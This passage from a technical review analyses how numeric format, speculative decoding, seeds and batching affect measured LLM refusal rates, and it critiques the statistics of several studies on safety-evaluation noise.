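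Such labels can exaggerate the number of flips. In a related experiment on batching, Kadadekar (2026), *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, reviewed 63 apparent label changes by hand and judged only 17 to be genuine. Many of the others were reworded refusals. This kind of review catches false alarms but cannot find real changes that the scorer missed.

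### Two seeds and one set of outputs

Kadadekar ran all three pairs with seeds 123 and 456, and all 12,018 outputs compared between the two seeds matched byte for byte. Greedy decoding does not use the seed, so the match provides no evidence about how refusals would vary under sampling.

It does show that this setup is repeatable. The hardware, software and prompts stayed the same, and the engine apparently handled one request at a time, since Kadadekar read its counters before and after each request. Nothing should therefore have changed the order in which the GPU added numbers. Because the noise floor was zero, when two runs in the rest of the study differ, the cause is very probably the change in configuration. A busy server that keeps regrouping requests may not be as repeatable.

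Chimeraforge's *TR144* (2026), a protocol written before the experiment, proposed the seed runs as a test of whether rare flips survive additional seeds. At temperature zero every flip survives, because additional seeds produce the same output. The protocol listed runs above temperature zero only as optional, and Kadadekar's synthesis lists the temperature sweep as not yet run.

The same protocol raised the minimum number of outputs from 17,555 to 55,895, partly because claims about rare events need more rows. More rows help only if they add information. If a model refuses 79 of 100 prompts, the standard error of its refusal rate is √(0.79 × 0.21/100), or 4.1 points. Two more greedy runs with new seeds each produce the same 79 refusals. An analyst who counts these as 237 refusals in 300 responses will calculate a standard error of 2.4 points, even though the extra runs add no information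 about how the model treats other harmful requests.

A standard formula makes the correction. If each of n prompts runs k times, and ρ is the correlation between the labels of repeated runs, the effective number of independent responses is

n_eff = nk / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

For identical copies ρ is 1, so n_eff is just n, however many times the prompts run.

Kadadekar observes that the safety rate has zero variance across the seeds, but in several places still counts the copies from different seeds as separate responses. The 95% interval for the Llama pair's AdvBench refusal rate, 72.8% to 84.1%, matches a calculation with 200 responses. AdvBench supplied only 100 prompts, which would give an interval of about 70% to 86%. For the 70-billion-parameter model, 700 responses to the same 100 prompts give an interval of 80.9% to 86.4%, whereas 100 responses would give roughly 75% to 90%.

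Pooling the two seeds with the BF16 runs lowers the reported minimum detectable effect to about 4.3 points, calculated from 600 responses per pair. Two thirds of those responses come from the seed runs, which are copies of each other. Across the study, more than half of the 44,066 additional outputs exactly repeat the text of another output.

### BF16 against FP16: nine contrasts

Switching between BF16 and FP16, with speculative decoding in both cases, changed 47% to 64% of outputs, depending on the model pair. The share of byte-identical outputs was 39.9% of 4,006 for the Llama pair, 36.2% for the larger Qwen pair and 52.7% for the smaller one. The study's abstract says that 36% to 53% of outputs changed, but that is the share that stayed the same.

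Kadadekar compared safety rates on three of the four safety sets, leaving out BBQ. A higher rate means safer responses, and each pair is listed in the table by its target model.

| Target and prompt set | FP16 | BF16 | Difference (points) | Cohen's h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, AdvBench | 79.0% | 78.0% | −1.0 | −0.024 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, jailbreak | 58.3% | 57.5% | −0.8 | −0.016 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, TruthfulQA | 56.0% | 55.3% | −0.7 | −0.014 |
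| Qwen2.5-3B, AdvBench | 97.0% | 97.0% | 0.0 | 0.000 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, jailbreak | 40.8% | 43.5% | +2.7 | +0.054 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, TruthfulQA | 48.0% | 50.3% | +2.3 | +0.046 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, AdvBench | 98.0% | 98.0% | 0.0 | 0.000 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, jailbreak | 57.5% | 59.3% | +1.8 | +0.036 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, TruthfulQA | 51.0% | 48.6% | −2.4 | −0.048 |

Every difference is below 3 points, and every h is well below 0.1. For both Qwen pairs, results changed more on the jailbreak prompts than on AdvBench. That fits the argument that rounding mainly affects borderline requests, though differences this small could also be due to chance.

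The BF16 rates appear to average seven runs of each prompt, one for each acceptance rule and one for each speculation length. A single run of 120 jailbreak prompts could not give 43.5%, because 52 refusals make 43.3% and 53 make 44.2%. Seven runs produce 840 responses, and 365 refusals out of 840 make 43.5%. The TruthfulQA rates are also consistent with seven runs if the scorer sometimes gives half a point.

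To explain the small differences, Kadadekar argues that rounding is "uncorrelated with the refusal classifier boundary". On this account, a rounding error is no more likely to push a response toward refusal than toward compliance, so the few flips it causes tend to cancel. The mixed signs in the table are consistent with this. But cancellation would limit only the net change, not the number of flips, and the table does not give the flip rate.

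Kadadekar also inspected 200 changed texts from each pair by hand and reports that none of the 600 crossed the refusal boundary where the FP16 text had not. If the 600 were a random sample of independent responses, this result would put the true share of such crossings among changed texts below about 0.5%.

Finding no changed refusal labels in the sample of 600 is hard to reconcile with the table. If the Qwen2.5-3B rates come from seven runs, at least 22 of that pair's 2,558 changed texts must be jailbreak responses whose label changed. The same calculation for all three pairs suggests that a random sample of 600 should contain four or five changed refusal labels, with about a 1% chance of containing none. The inspection may have counted only changes from refusal to compliance. Both Qwen pairs moved towards refusal on the jailbreak prompts, so their net changes would not have counted, and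 finding none would be unsurprising.

### Testing the claim of equivalence

Kadadekar reports that all nine contrasts pass TOST at ±3 points, but the jailbreak contrast for Qwen2.5-3B cannot pass. Its observed difference is 2.7 points, which leaves only 0.3 points for statistical uncertainty.

Take the pairing that is most favourable to the claim, in which 2.7% of prompts flip, all towards refusal, and every other label stays the same. Each prompt then contributes a difference of 1 with probability 0.027 and 0 otherwise. The variance is 0.027 × 0.973, or 0.0263, and the standard error is √(0.0263/n). To pass, the test needs

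1.645 × √(0.0263/n) < 0.003

n > (1.645/0.003)² × 0.0263 ≈ 7,900

The test therefore needs about 7,900 independent pairs, but this prompt set has only 120. With 120 pairs, the 90% interval runs from 0.3 to 5.1 points, far outside the margin. Treating all 840 responses as independent would still give an interval of 1.8 to 3.6 points. If 10% of the 120 prompts flipped, some in each direction, with the same net change, the interval would widen to between −2.0 and 7.4 points.

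According to the study's appendix, its software runs the test on a table with one row per arm and prompt set, giving the number of responses and the number that were safe. These totals do not record which prompts changed outcome between arms, so a correct calculation has to treat the arms as independent. Passing would then require about 147,000 responses in each arm. With 120, the interval would run from about −8 to 13 points. The published "pass" would make sense if it meant only that the observed difference was below 3 points, but that is not an equivalence test.

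Other contrasts have the same problem. For the smaller Qwen pair, the best-case interval on the jailbreak prompts reaches 3.8 points. The two larger TruthfulQA differences come from 50 prompts each and also have this problem if each change is worth at least half a point.

The AdvBench contrasts come closer to supporting the claim. If none of the 100 prompts flipped for either Qwen pair, the 95% upper bound on each pair's true flip rate would be just below 3%. But equal totals could hide flips in opposite directions, and refusal rates of 97% and 98% leave little room to detect a shift towards more refusal. For the Llama pair, a single flip among 100 prompts would pass by the formula above, but that formula is unreliable with so few flips, and an exact calculation allows a true flip rate of up to 4.7%.

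The reported minimum detectable effects, 7.4 to 8.3 points, are more than twice the margin, even though they assume 468 or 420 prompts with all the safety sets pooled. For the 120 jailbreak prompts alone, the same formula gives about 18 points for Qwen2.5-3B. That figure is too high for paired data with few flips, because the formula treats the arms as independent. But even if all the flips went in the same direction, McNemar's test would need six of them to detect a difference, which is a net change of 5 points on 120 prompts.

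### The missing BF16 arm

Another limitation of the BF16 runs is that no target model answered the prompts alone. The runs produced 12,018 outputs, or 4,006 for each pair. All of these were speculative, since two acceptance rules on 953 prompts give 1,906 outputs and five speculation lengths on 420 prompts give the other 2,100.

The study's AdvBench summary lists BF16 rates for speculative decoding beside target-only rates from FP16, so format and decoding method change together. Running the three targets alone in BF16 would have supplied the missing baseline with only 2,859 more outputs. The protocol proposed the BF16 runs to separate effects specific to FP16 from the general behaviour of speculative decoding, and separating them also requires that baseline.

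The existing data can still isolate the effect of the format under speculative decoding if both arms average the same runs. In FP16, Qwen2.5-3B refused 40.8% of jailbreak prompts both alone and under typical acceptance, but Chimeraforge lists 39.2% at every speculation length. Averaging seven FP16 runs in the same way as the BF16 runs gives about 39.6%, assuming that strict rejection sampling also gave 40.8%. This increases the difference from BF16, already the largest contrast, from 2.7 points to about 3.9, so the observed difference itself is outside the three-point margin. For Qwen2.5-1.5B on TruthfulQA, the same adjustment reduces the difference from −2.4 points to about −1.0.

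The BF16 results therefore do not establish equivalence, but Kadadekar saw no large shift in safety rates, even though about half or more of the texts changed. If the arms are treated as independent, the 90% intervals for the differences in refusal rate extend to about 13 points at most, so a collapse in refusals on these prompts is very unlikely, though smaller effects remain possible. Kadadekar acknowledges in the synthesis that the study cannot rule out changes of 1 to 3 points within a single comparison.

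## Repeated sampling: how seeds move refusal decisions

Unlike Kadadekar, Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, varied the seed both at temperature zero and above it, and found that many prompts are refused with one seed but not with another. A short variance formula explains why the overall refusal rate can still stay almost unchanged.

### Twenty responses per prompt

The study first appeared in December 2025, and the figures here come from its October 2026 revision. Larsen used 876 harmful prompts and added no jailbreak text. Of these, 491 came from AdvBench and 385 from HarmBench, another standard collection. Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B each answered every prompt at temperatures of 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0, with five seeds at each temperature. That made 20 responses per prompt from each model, and 70,080 in all.

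Claude 3.5 Haiku judged each response and labeled it "refuse", "comply" or "partial", where "partial" means the response gave limited information with warnings. Llama 3.1 70B also judged the responses from two of the models.

Larsen summarizes each prompt with a Safety Stability Index (SSI), the share of its responses that have its most common label:

SSI = max(n_refuse, n_partial, n_comply) / N

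Here each n counts the responses with one label, and N is the total. A prompt with 14 refusals, 4 partial answers and 2 compliant ones has an index of 14/20, or 0.7. If all the labels agree, the index is 1, and with three labels it cannot fall below one third. A prompt counts as unstable if its index is below 0.8.

### Mixed labels at each temperature

The table shows the percentage of prompts to which the Claude judge gave more than one label across the five seeds at a single temperature.

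| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9 | 5.1 | 9.2 | 12.0 |
| 0.3 | 9.9 | 12.7 | 15.4 | 17.6 |
| 0.7 | 11.3 | 17.2 | 20.1 | 18.6 |
| 1.0 | 12.6 | 23.6 | 22.8 | 18.4 |

Higher temperatures generally produced more mixed labels, though for Qwen 3 almost all of the increase came between 0 and 0.3. Across all 20 responses, 18% to 28% of prompts had mixed labels, depending on the model.

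Larsen calls these percentages flip rates, but they are higher than the flip rate between two runs, because each additional run is another chance to get a different label. If a model complies with a prompt 5% of the time and otherwise refuses, five responses will include both compliance and refusal about 23% of the time, and twenty responses about 64% of the time.

We can estimate the flip rate between two seeds from the published averages of the index. Five seeds form 10 pairs, of which 4 disagree when the seeds split four to one and 6 disagree when they split three to two. By this estimate, two seeds produce different labels on roughly 2% to 6% of prompts at temperature 0 and 6% to 13% at temperature 1.0.

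Larsen also measured how often a single response's label matched the majority label across the five seeds. For Llama 3.1 8B, with the Llama judge, agreement was 98.7% at temperature 0, 95.1% at 0.3, 92.8% at 0.7 and 90.3% at 1.0. With all temperatures pooled and the majority taken over 20 responses, agreement was 92.5%.

These figures restate the stability index, which is the chance that a randomly chosen response matches the majority of its own group, so they are not separate evidence of instability. They also make a single response look more reliable than it is, since the response helps to determine the majority it is compared with. If a model refuses a prompt half the time and complies half the time, a response will match the majority of its own group of five about 69% of the time, but a new response will match it only 50% of the time. Larsen calls the majority label "ground truth", but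 a prompt like this has no single correct label, because the model refuses it with some probability rather than always or never.

### Which prompts vary, and between which labels

The instability was concentrated in requests for copyrighted material, such as passages from books. Larsen sorted the prompts into topics by keyword and found 112 copyright requests. Their average index was 0.57, and 89% were unstable, compared with 22% of the prompts about hacking and none of the 15 about self-harm. One copyright request drew 2 refusals, 11 partial answers and 7 compliant ones.

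The exact percentages are less reliable than the ranking. At those percentages, the copyright, hacking and misinformation topics would together include about 132 unstable prompts, but the highest total reported for any one model is about 125. Some prompts may have counted towards more than one topic.

Prompts with blatant words such as "bomb" or "kill" were somewhat more stable than the rest, although the correlation was weak (0.18). Both results fit the earlier argument that labels should change mostly on borderline prompts. They also suggest that measured instability depends strongly on the choice of prompts. A set with no copyright requests would probably have shown much less instability.

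Many of the changes were also between neighbouring labels. Averaged over the four models, 24.9% of prompts had mixed labels across the 20 responses. This fell to 17.8% when Larsen counted partial answers as compliance and to 11.4% when he counted them as refusals.

About 4% of prompts drew both an outright refusal and outright compliance. These prompts stay mixed whichever way partial answers are counted, while every other mixed prompt stays mixed under only one of the two rules. Adding the two percentages therefore counts the first group twice, which is why the sum, 29.2%, is 4.3 points higher than the original 24.9%. For another 13.5% of prompts, the labels varied only between refusal and a partial answer, and for about 7%, only between a partial answer and compliance.

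### Temperature zero: changed texts and a changeable judge

At temperature zero, the five seeds amount to five reruns, but 5% to 12% of prompts had mixed labels. Larsen checked which responses had changed and traced the mixed labels to two sources. Llama 3.1 gave byte-identical responses in all five runs for 73.4% of prompts, while Qwen 2.5 did so for only 17.6%.

The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, was the other source of variation because it ran at its default temperature of 1.0 and could give the same text different labels. The published figures allow a breakdown by source for the two models whose texts Larsen compared.

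| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts with five identical texts | 643 | 154 |
| Mixed labels among them | 1 | 9 |
| Prompts with at least one different text | 233 | 722 |
| Mixed labels among them | 44 | 72 |

When all five texts for a prompt are identical, any difference in their labels must come from the judge. The judge gave mixed labels to 0.2% of such prompts with Llama and 5.8% with Qwen. If it was equally inconsistent on the other prompts, it alone would account for about 51 of the 81 mixed-label prompts among Qwen's 876, but only one or two of Llama's 45. This estimate is rough, because texts that change between runs may also be harder to judge. Still, Qwen 2.5's result at temperature zero may reflect the judge as much as the model.

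The choice of judge also affects the measured share of prompts with mixed labels. The Claude and Llama judges agreed on 89.1% of responses from the two models they both labeled. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share of prompts with mixed labels across all 20 responses was 27.3% with the Claude judge and 32% with the Llama judge. When Larsen kept only responses on which the judges agreed, the share for the two models together fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. He warns that this drop does not measure the judges' errors, since the filter also removes responses that really are borderline.

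Larsen's low byte-identity seems to conflict with the 100% that Kadadekar found between two seeds, also at temperature zero in vLLM. Batching probably explains the difference. Larsen processed prompts in batches of 32 without settings that make results repeatable, and the other requests in a batch can change the order in which the GPU adds numbers. Kadadekar probably sent one request at a time, judging from his data collection method.

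The number format may have made the effect of batching larger. Larsen's list of settings omits the format, but if he kept vLLM's default, any model published in BF16 ran in BF16, which rounds more coarsely than the FP16 of Kadadekar's seed runs. BF16 alone would not be enough to make output vary between runs, since Du and colleagues' BF16 output repeated exactly with one request at a time. Larsen and Kadadekar also used different models, GPUs and versions of vLLM, so only a controlled experiment could confirm that batching was the cause.

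*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), a study of encoded harmful requests, supports this explanation. Only 12% to 58% of responses were byte-identical in its greedy reruns, which the paper attributes to changes in batch composition. Its judge, run at temperature zero, changed its verdict in 1.0% to 4.3% of cases, about the same range as the two-seed estimate for Larsen's greedy runs. These changes nearly cancelled out, but the harm gap, one of the paper's summary measures, still moved by 0.01 to 0.06 over four to eight reruns of each model.

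### The variance of a refusal rate

Suppose an evaluator draws n prompts at random from a large pool and runs each with K seeds. Let p_i be the probability that the model refuses prompt i. If a refusal counts as 1 and any other response as 0, a single response to prompt i has variance p_i(1 − p_i). Averaging over K seeds and n prompts divides this variance by nK, so seeds contribute E[p(1 − p)]/(nK) to the variance of the measured refusal rate, where E is the average over prompts.

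The choice of prompts adds to this, because another sample from the pool would contain easier or harder ones. If Var(p) is the variance of the refusal probabilities in the pool, the choice of n prompts contributes Var(p)/n. The variance of the measured refusal rate R is the sum of the two parts:

Var(R) = Var(p)/n + E[p(1 − p)]/(nK)

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) derives the same result for test scores in general. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calls the first part data noise and the second prediction noise. Adding prompts reduces both, but adding seeds reduces only prediction noise.

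If a model always refuses 90 of 100 prompts and complies with the other 10 half the time, each of those 10 has a 50% chance of flipping between two seeds, so about 5 of the 100 prompts flip. Flips towards refusal are as likely as flips towards compliance, so the expected net change in the number of refusals is zero.

The actual net change will rarely be exactly zero. The number of borderline prompts refused with one seed has a variance of 10 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 2.5, and a standard deviation of 1.6, which is 1.6 percentage points on 100 prompts. Averaging five seeds reduces the standard deviation to 0.7 points.

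These standard deviations cover only the uncertainty due to seeds. If the evaluator wants the refusal rate for the whole pool, the choice of prompts contributes a further standard deviation of 1.5 points. The combined standard deviation is 2.2 points with one seed and 1.7 with five, and it stays above 1.5 however many seeds the evaluator runs. Collecting the same number of responses, 500, from 500 different prompts would reduce it to 1.0. Wang criticizes studies that measure noise only by repeating the same questions, because the resulting spread leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of questions. That spread is the right measure only if the evaluator cares about those particular questions and no others.

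The formula also connects flips to the overall rate. The chance that a prompt flips between two seeds is 2p(1 − p), so if F is the expected flip rate, the seeds' contribution to the variance is half of F, divided by nK. With one seed, the standard deviation due to the seed is

√(F / 2n)

For Llama 3.1 8B at temperature 1.0, F is at most about 13%, so the standard deviation of the refusal rate over 876 prompts is at most about 0.9 points, even though 23.6% of the prompts had mixed labels. With 100 prompts of the same kind, the standard deviation could be as high as 2.6 points. Larsen warns that evaluators using different seeds could reach contradictory conclusions about the same model. This is a real risk for single prompts and small test sets, but much less likely for an overall rate measured on hundreds of prompts.

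All of this assumes that the seed affects each prompt independently, which may not be true. *Evaluation is All You Need* (Zhu, Sun et al., 2025) explains that vLLM generates a new seed for each request if the user does not set one. A user who sets one seed for every request may therefore give every prompt the same sequence of random numbers, which can push many borderline prompts in the same direction. In the extreme case, all 10 borderline prompts in the example would be refused or answered together, and the standard deviation would be 5 points instead of 1.6. Giving each prompt its own seed avoids this.

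### Greedy decoding and paired comparisons

Greedy decoding would remove the variation between seeds, but Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce variance. In the example, greedy decoding would fix one label for each of the 10 borderline prompts. If five were labeled compliance, the measured compliance rate would still be 5%, but it would depend entirely on which borderline prompts were in the test. The total standard deviation would still be 2.2 points, and extra seeds could no longer reduce it.

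Greedy decoding can also change the measured compliance rate. If the model complied with those 10 prompts 40% of the time, sampling would give an average compliance rate of 4%, while greedy decoding might give zero by always choosing the more likely outcome. For some prompts, the risk that greedy decoding hides appears to be small. Howard and colleagues took prompts that their models had answered harmlessly under greedy decoding and sampled responses at temperature 2. Only 0.72% to 1.40% of those responses were harmful.

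An operator who wants to know whether speculative decoding changes refusals at temperature 0.7 has an easier task than estimating the rate for the whole pool. The same prompts go to both arms, so differences in difficulty between prompts largely cancel. Write A and B for the two arms and d for the difference between their measured refusal rates. If the arms use independent seeds, the variance is

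Var(d) = Var(p_A − p_B)/n + (E[p_A(1 − p_A)] + E[p_B(1 − p_B)])/(nK)

If speculative decoding has no effect, p_A equals p_B for every prompt and the first term disappears. In the example, the difference then has a standard deviation of 2.2 points with one seed per arm and 1.0 with five. With one seed, the 90% confidence interval extends about 3.7 points either side of the observed difference, so a test of equivalence within 3 points would usually fail even if the observed difference were zero. With five seeds, it extends only 1.6 points, and the test could pass.

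Extra seeds are more useful for comparing two configurations than for estimating a single rate. Wang found a similar pattern on benchmarks of ability, where prediction noise usually exceeded data noise when models were compared question by question. On a programming benchmark with 164 questions, an unpaired comparison with one answer per question needed a difference of about 11 points to reach statistical significance. Pairing the questions and averaging over many answers reduced this to between 2 and 4 points. Wang compared different models. Two configurations of the same model should have more borderline prompts in common, so the gain from pairing and averaging should be at least as large.

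### Safety scores over several seeds

Few papers report safety scores for more than one seed. In *From Detection to Refusal*, Chu, Sun and Weng (2026) did so to check a method that makes models safer by scaling some of their weights. They tested six models with five seeds on 100 harmful prompts containing text from the GCG attack. Llama Guard, a model trained to detect unsafe content, judged the responses.

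The table shows the results for the unmodified models. The last column gives the largest standard deviation that independent seeds could produce, which would occur if every prompt had the same chance of a safe response.

| Model | Mean safety rate | Standard deviation across seeds (points) | Maximum from the formula (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 80.2% | 2.8 | 4.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 55.8% | 1.8 | 5.0 |
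| Mistral 7B | 44.8% | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| Guanaco 7B | 13.0% | 2.7 | 3.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 29.4% | 3.2 | 4.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 55.6% | 2.7 | 5.0 |

All six standard deviations are below the maximum, as the formula predicts. They are also above the 1.6 points of the worked example, probably because the attack makes more prompts borderline. Llama 2's low value suggests that most prompts were reliably safe or reliably unsafe for that model, while nearly every prompt may have been uncertain for Mistral. These comparisons are tentative because a standard deviation from only five seeds is imprecise. The true value could plausibly be from about 0.6 to 2.9 times the observed one.

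Chu and colleagues hardly needed the extra seeds for their own purpose, because their method raised the average safety rate by 19 to 64 points, far more than any variation between seeds. The effect of a change in serving configuration can be much smaller. In Kadadekar's experiment, the differences between BF16 and FP16 were all below 3 points, about the size of one standard deviation in Chu and colleagues' results. Above temperature zero, an effect that small would be very hard to detect with 100 prompts and one seed.

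Seed variation does not explain every difference between scores. Chu and colleagues say it can account for small discrepancies between single-run scores elsewhere in their paper, but the unmodified Llama 3 model scores 72% in one of their comparisons and 84% in another. With a standard deviation of 2.8 points per run, the difference between two runs should have a standard deviation of about 4.0 points, so a 12-point gap is about three standard deviations. Something else probably changed as well, such as the attack text.

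In *Patching LLMs Like Software*, Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) report much smaller differences between seeds. They measured how often models produced toxic text on 120 prompts, and the rates for two seeds differed by at most 1.2 percentage points in all twelve comparisons. But none of the twelve rates for the second seed matches a whole number of prompts out of 120. A rate of 93.1%, for example, falls between 111 prompts (92.5%) and 112 (93.3%). So these results are weak evidence that seeds have little effect.

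Results from reasoning benchmarks can make seeds look more important than they are. Zhu and colleagues tested models on competition mathematics and science questions with 16 fixed seeds, and found that scores varied far more between seeds than between two identical reruns. However, each rerun score averaged 64 answers per question, each generated with a new seed. Each fixed-seed score averaged 16 answers per question, but reusing the seed mostly produced the same answers again. For the smallest model, no score changed after the second repetition. The fixed-seed scores therefore relied on roughly one independent answer per question, so the formula predicts that they will show about eight times as much variation due to seeds as the rerun scores, even if no seed is unusual.

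### When a stable average is enough

The overall compliance rate is enough to estimate how many harmful answers a service will give, provided that its traffic resembles the test prompts. If the rate is 5%, 10,000 harmful requests will produce about 500 compliant answers. The estimate is the same whether the model complies with 10 prompts in 100 half the time or with 5 prompts in 100 every time.

The probability of compliance for each request matters when some requests are more dangerous or more common than others. Suppose a model complies with one request 2% of the time. In about 90% of tests with five seeds, all five will produce refusals, and in those cases the prompt will look stable. If 1,000 people send that request, about 20 will get an answer. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) criticizes studies of instability, including Larsen's,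 for reporting how often answers switch without converting this into the number of incidents to expect at realistic volumes.

Flips between seeds also matter to an operator who looks through the flipped prompts for signs that a new configuration has caused harm. In the worked example, about five prompts flip between two seeds even if the configuration has no effect, so five flips are no evidence against the configuration. Testing one of those prompts alone takes far more data than testing the average. Detecting a rise in its compliance rate from 50% to 60% with 80% probability would take nearly 400 responses to that prompt in each arm.

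## Experiments that measure the variation between identical runs

Greedy decoding removes variation from seeds, but Larsen's greedy reruns still produced different texts, some with different labels. An operator comparing two greedy runs therefore needs to know the noise floor, which is the flip rate between runs with identical configurations. If an unchanged server flips 1% of labels when it answers the same prompts again, a 1% flip rate after switching on speculative decoding is no evidence against speculative decoding.

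### How other requests change a reply

A busy server groups waiting requests into a batch, because a GPU can continue many texts at once in little more time than it needs for one. In Chimeraforge's *Technical Report 138 v2* (2026), a small Llama model on a laptop GPU answered 1.8 prompts per second when it processed them one at a time and 47.5 per second when it processed them in batches of 32.

Batching also changes the arithmetic, as Horace He explained in Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). Traffic determines the batch size, which determines how the GPU's kernels, the routines that do the arithmetic, divide up their sums. When a batch is large, each of the GPU's processors can compute whole sums. When it is small, this would leave some processors idle, so a kernel may split each sum into parts, give the parts to different processors and combine the results.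 For example, a kernel might add the same 100 numbers in one running sum under heavy traffic but in five sums of 20 under light traffic.

Because of rounding, splitting a sum in different ways can give slightly different logits. When the top two logits are close, this can change the next token even if the user's request is the same.

Thinking Machines reports that the kernels that generate text almost never add numbers in an order that depends on which GPU processor finishes first. It therefore rejects the common explanation that identical runs differ because the processors finish in an unpredictable order. Multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times gave exactly the same result every time. A server would repeat its output if it received the same requests in the same batches, but users cannot arrange this because the rest of the batch comes from other people.

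Thinking Machines sent a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other 8 as "New York City". Both are correct, so a scorer that checked the birthplace would have given every reply the same label.

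### Batch-invariant kernels and their cost

Batch-invariant kernels add up the numbers for each request in the same order, whatever else is in the batch. Three operations in a typical model need them: normalization, matrix multiplication and attention, the step that combines information from earlier tokens. For matrix multiplication, Thinking Machines divided the work the same way for every batch size.

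Attention was harder, because engines usually split its long sums into as many parts as will keep the GPU busy. Thinking Machines fixed the size of the parts instead of their number. A sum over 1,000 earlier tokens then always splits into three parts of 256 and one of 232, instead of four parts of 250 at one moment and two of 500 at another. The order of addition also has to stay the same when the engine processes a long prompt in several pieces or reuses work from an earlier prompt. With these changes, the 1,000 replies about Feynman were identical.

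Batch-invariant kernels are slower. The matrix multiplication kernel ran about 20% slower than the standard library's. An 8-billion-parameter model took 26 seconds to write 1,000 short replies with vLLM's ordinary kernels, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds with an improved attention kernel, although Thinking Machines had put little effort into speed. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, another open-source engine, adopted the same approach.

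Gond, Kamath and colleagues object in *LLM-42* that these kernels slow down every request, including those that do not need repeatable output. Switching off batching would also make output repeatable, but they point out that it severely reduces the number of requests a server can handle.

### Seven exact features and two noise floors

*Exact on Paper* (Rane, 2026) measured the noise floor with ordinary kernels, then repeated the experiment with batch-invariant ones. The experiment used a single 4-billion-parameter Qwen model in BF16, served by vLLM on one consumer GPU with greedy decoding. The model answered 3,380 items from five benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and programming. The grades record only whether each answer was right, so they measure capability rather than safety.

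Rane ran an unchanged reference configuration five times. Three runs were plain restarts with the requests in the same order, and two put the same requests in a different order, which changes which requests share a batch. Nine further runs each changed one setting. Seven of the changes were to features that would leave greedy output untouched in exact arithmetic:

- reusing cached work between prompts that begin alike
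- processing long prompts in chunks
- limiting the engine to 16 simultaneous requests
- turning off CUDA graphs, which replay recorded sequences of GPU operations
- three forms of speculative decoding

The other two changes stored either the weights or the cache of intermediate results in FP8, which loses precision by design.

| Compared with the reference runs | Texts changed, ordinary kernels | Grades flipped, ordinary kernels | Grades flipped, batch-invariant kernels |
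|---|---|---|---|
| Restart, same order | 24.6% | 1.38% | 0 |
| Restart, different order | 29.0% | 1.72% | 0 |
| Seven exact features | 28.5–31.0% | 1.47–1.78% | 0 |
| FP8 cache | 54.2% | 3.36% | 3.91% |
| FP8 weights | 55.4% | 3.38% | 3.43% |

With ordinary kernels, the exact features flipped grades about as often as reordering the requests did. On one word problem, all three restarts gave the correct answer, 26. The run that reused cached work matched their text for the first 46%, then included one extra word, and the reasoning that followed ended at 13. Other items changed from wrong to right, and the model's overall accuracy with this feature changed by only 0.02 points.

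Accuracy stayed within one point for every configuration, even the two with FP8, so a team that checked only accuracy would have approved all nine changes. But compared with the first reference run, the FP8 cache changed 63 answers from wrong to right and 61 from right to wrong.

The conclusions depended on the choice of floor. Three of the seven exact features (turning off CUDA graphs and two of the forms of speculative decoding) flipped significantly more grades than the restarts did, but so did both reordered runs, in which no setting had changed. None of the seven flipped significantly more grades than reordering did. Reordering is the more realistic floor because real traffic never arrives in the same order twice.

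With batch-invariant kernels, none of the seven exact features changed a token on any of the 3,380 items. Rane puts the upper limit on each feature's true rate of changed texts at 0.09%. Counters inside the engine confirmed that the features were running, so inactive features do not explain the identical output. For example, the engine accepted 66% of the tokens that a separate draft model proposed. The batch-invariant kernels ran only about 4% slower on Rane's GPU, which other jobs were also using.

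Grades flipped most often on long answers. On competition mathematics, where answers could run to 4,096 tokens, the exact features flipped 4.5% to 6.5% of grades. On multiple-choice questions about general knowledge, they flipped at most 0.4%. Output length predicted which items would flip almost as well as the gap between the leading tokens did. If the first few tokens determine whether a model refuses, the floor for refusals should be closer to the floor for multiple-choice questions, but Rane's data cannot confirm this.

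### What the excess over the floor measures

For each item, Rane calculates the excess as the share of pairs in which the new configuration's grade differs from a reference run's, minus the share of reference-run pairs in which the two grades differ. The FP8 cache's excess over the reordering floor averaged 1.65 percentage points across items, with a lower bound of 1.19.

With batch-invariant kernels, which removed the noise between identical runs, the FP8 cache flipped 3.91% of the grades. Without those kernels, subtracting the noise floor gave an estimate of only 1.65%. Simple algebra shows why subtracting the floor can hide part of an effect.

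Let p be the probability that the reference configuration answers an item correctly, and q the probability under the new configuration. If the runs are independent, a new run differs from a reference run with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p), and two reference runs differ with probability 2p(1 − p). The excess is therefore

[p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)] − 2p(1 − p) = (q − p)(1 − 2p)

An item that the reference always gets right and the new configuration gets right 90% of the time has an excess of 0.1, equal to the drop in accuracy. But if the reference gets an item right half the time, 1 − 2p is zero, so the excess is zero however often the new configuration gets it right. The excess can also be negative. If p is 0.8 and q is 0.9, it is −0.06, because the change has made the item's result more predictable.

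The same formula holds for refusals. Suppose a model refuses a borderline prompt 50% of the time and a new configuration cuts this to 20%. The prompt's flip rate stays at 50%, so its excess is zero, even though the model is now much more likely to give a harmful answer. The overall refusal rate would also fall, unless refusals rose enough on other prompts to offset the change. An evaluator therefore needs the net change in refusal rate as well as the excess flip rate.

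Batch-invariant kernels avoid the problem by making every greedy run of a configuration produce the same output. Each p is then either 0 or 1, and no flip has to be discounted as variation between identical runs.

### Why one pair of runs is not enough

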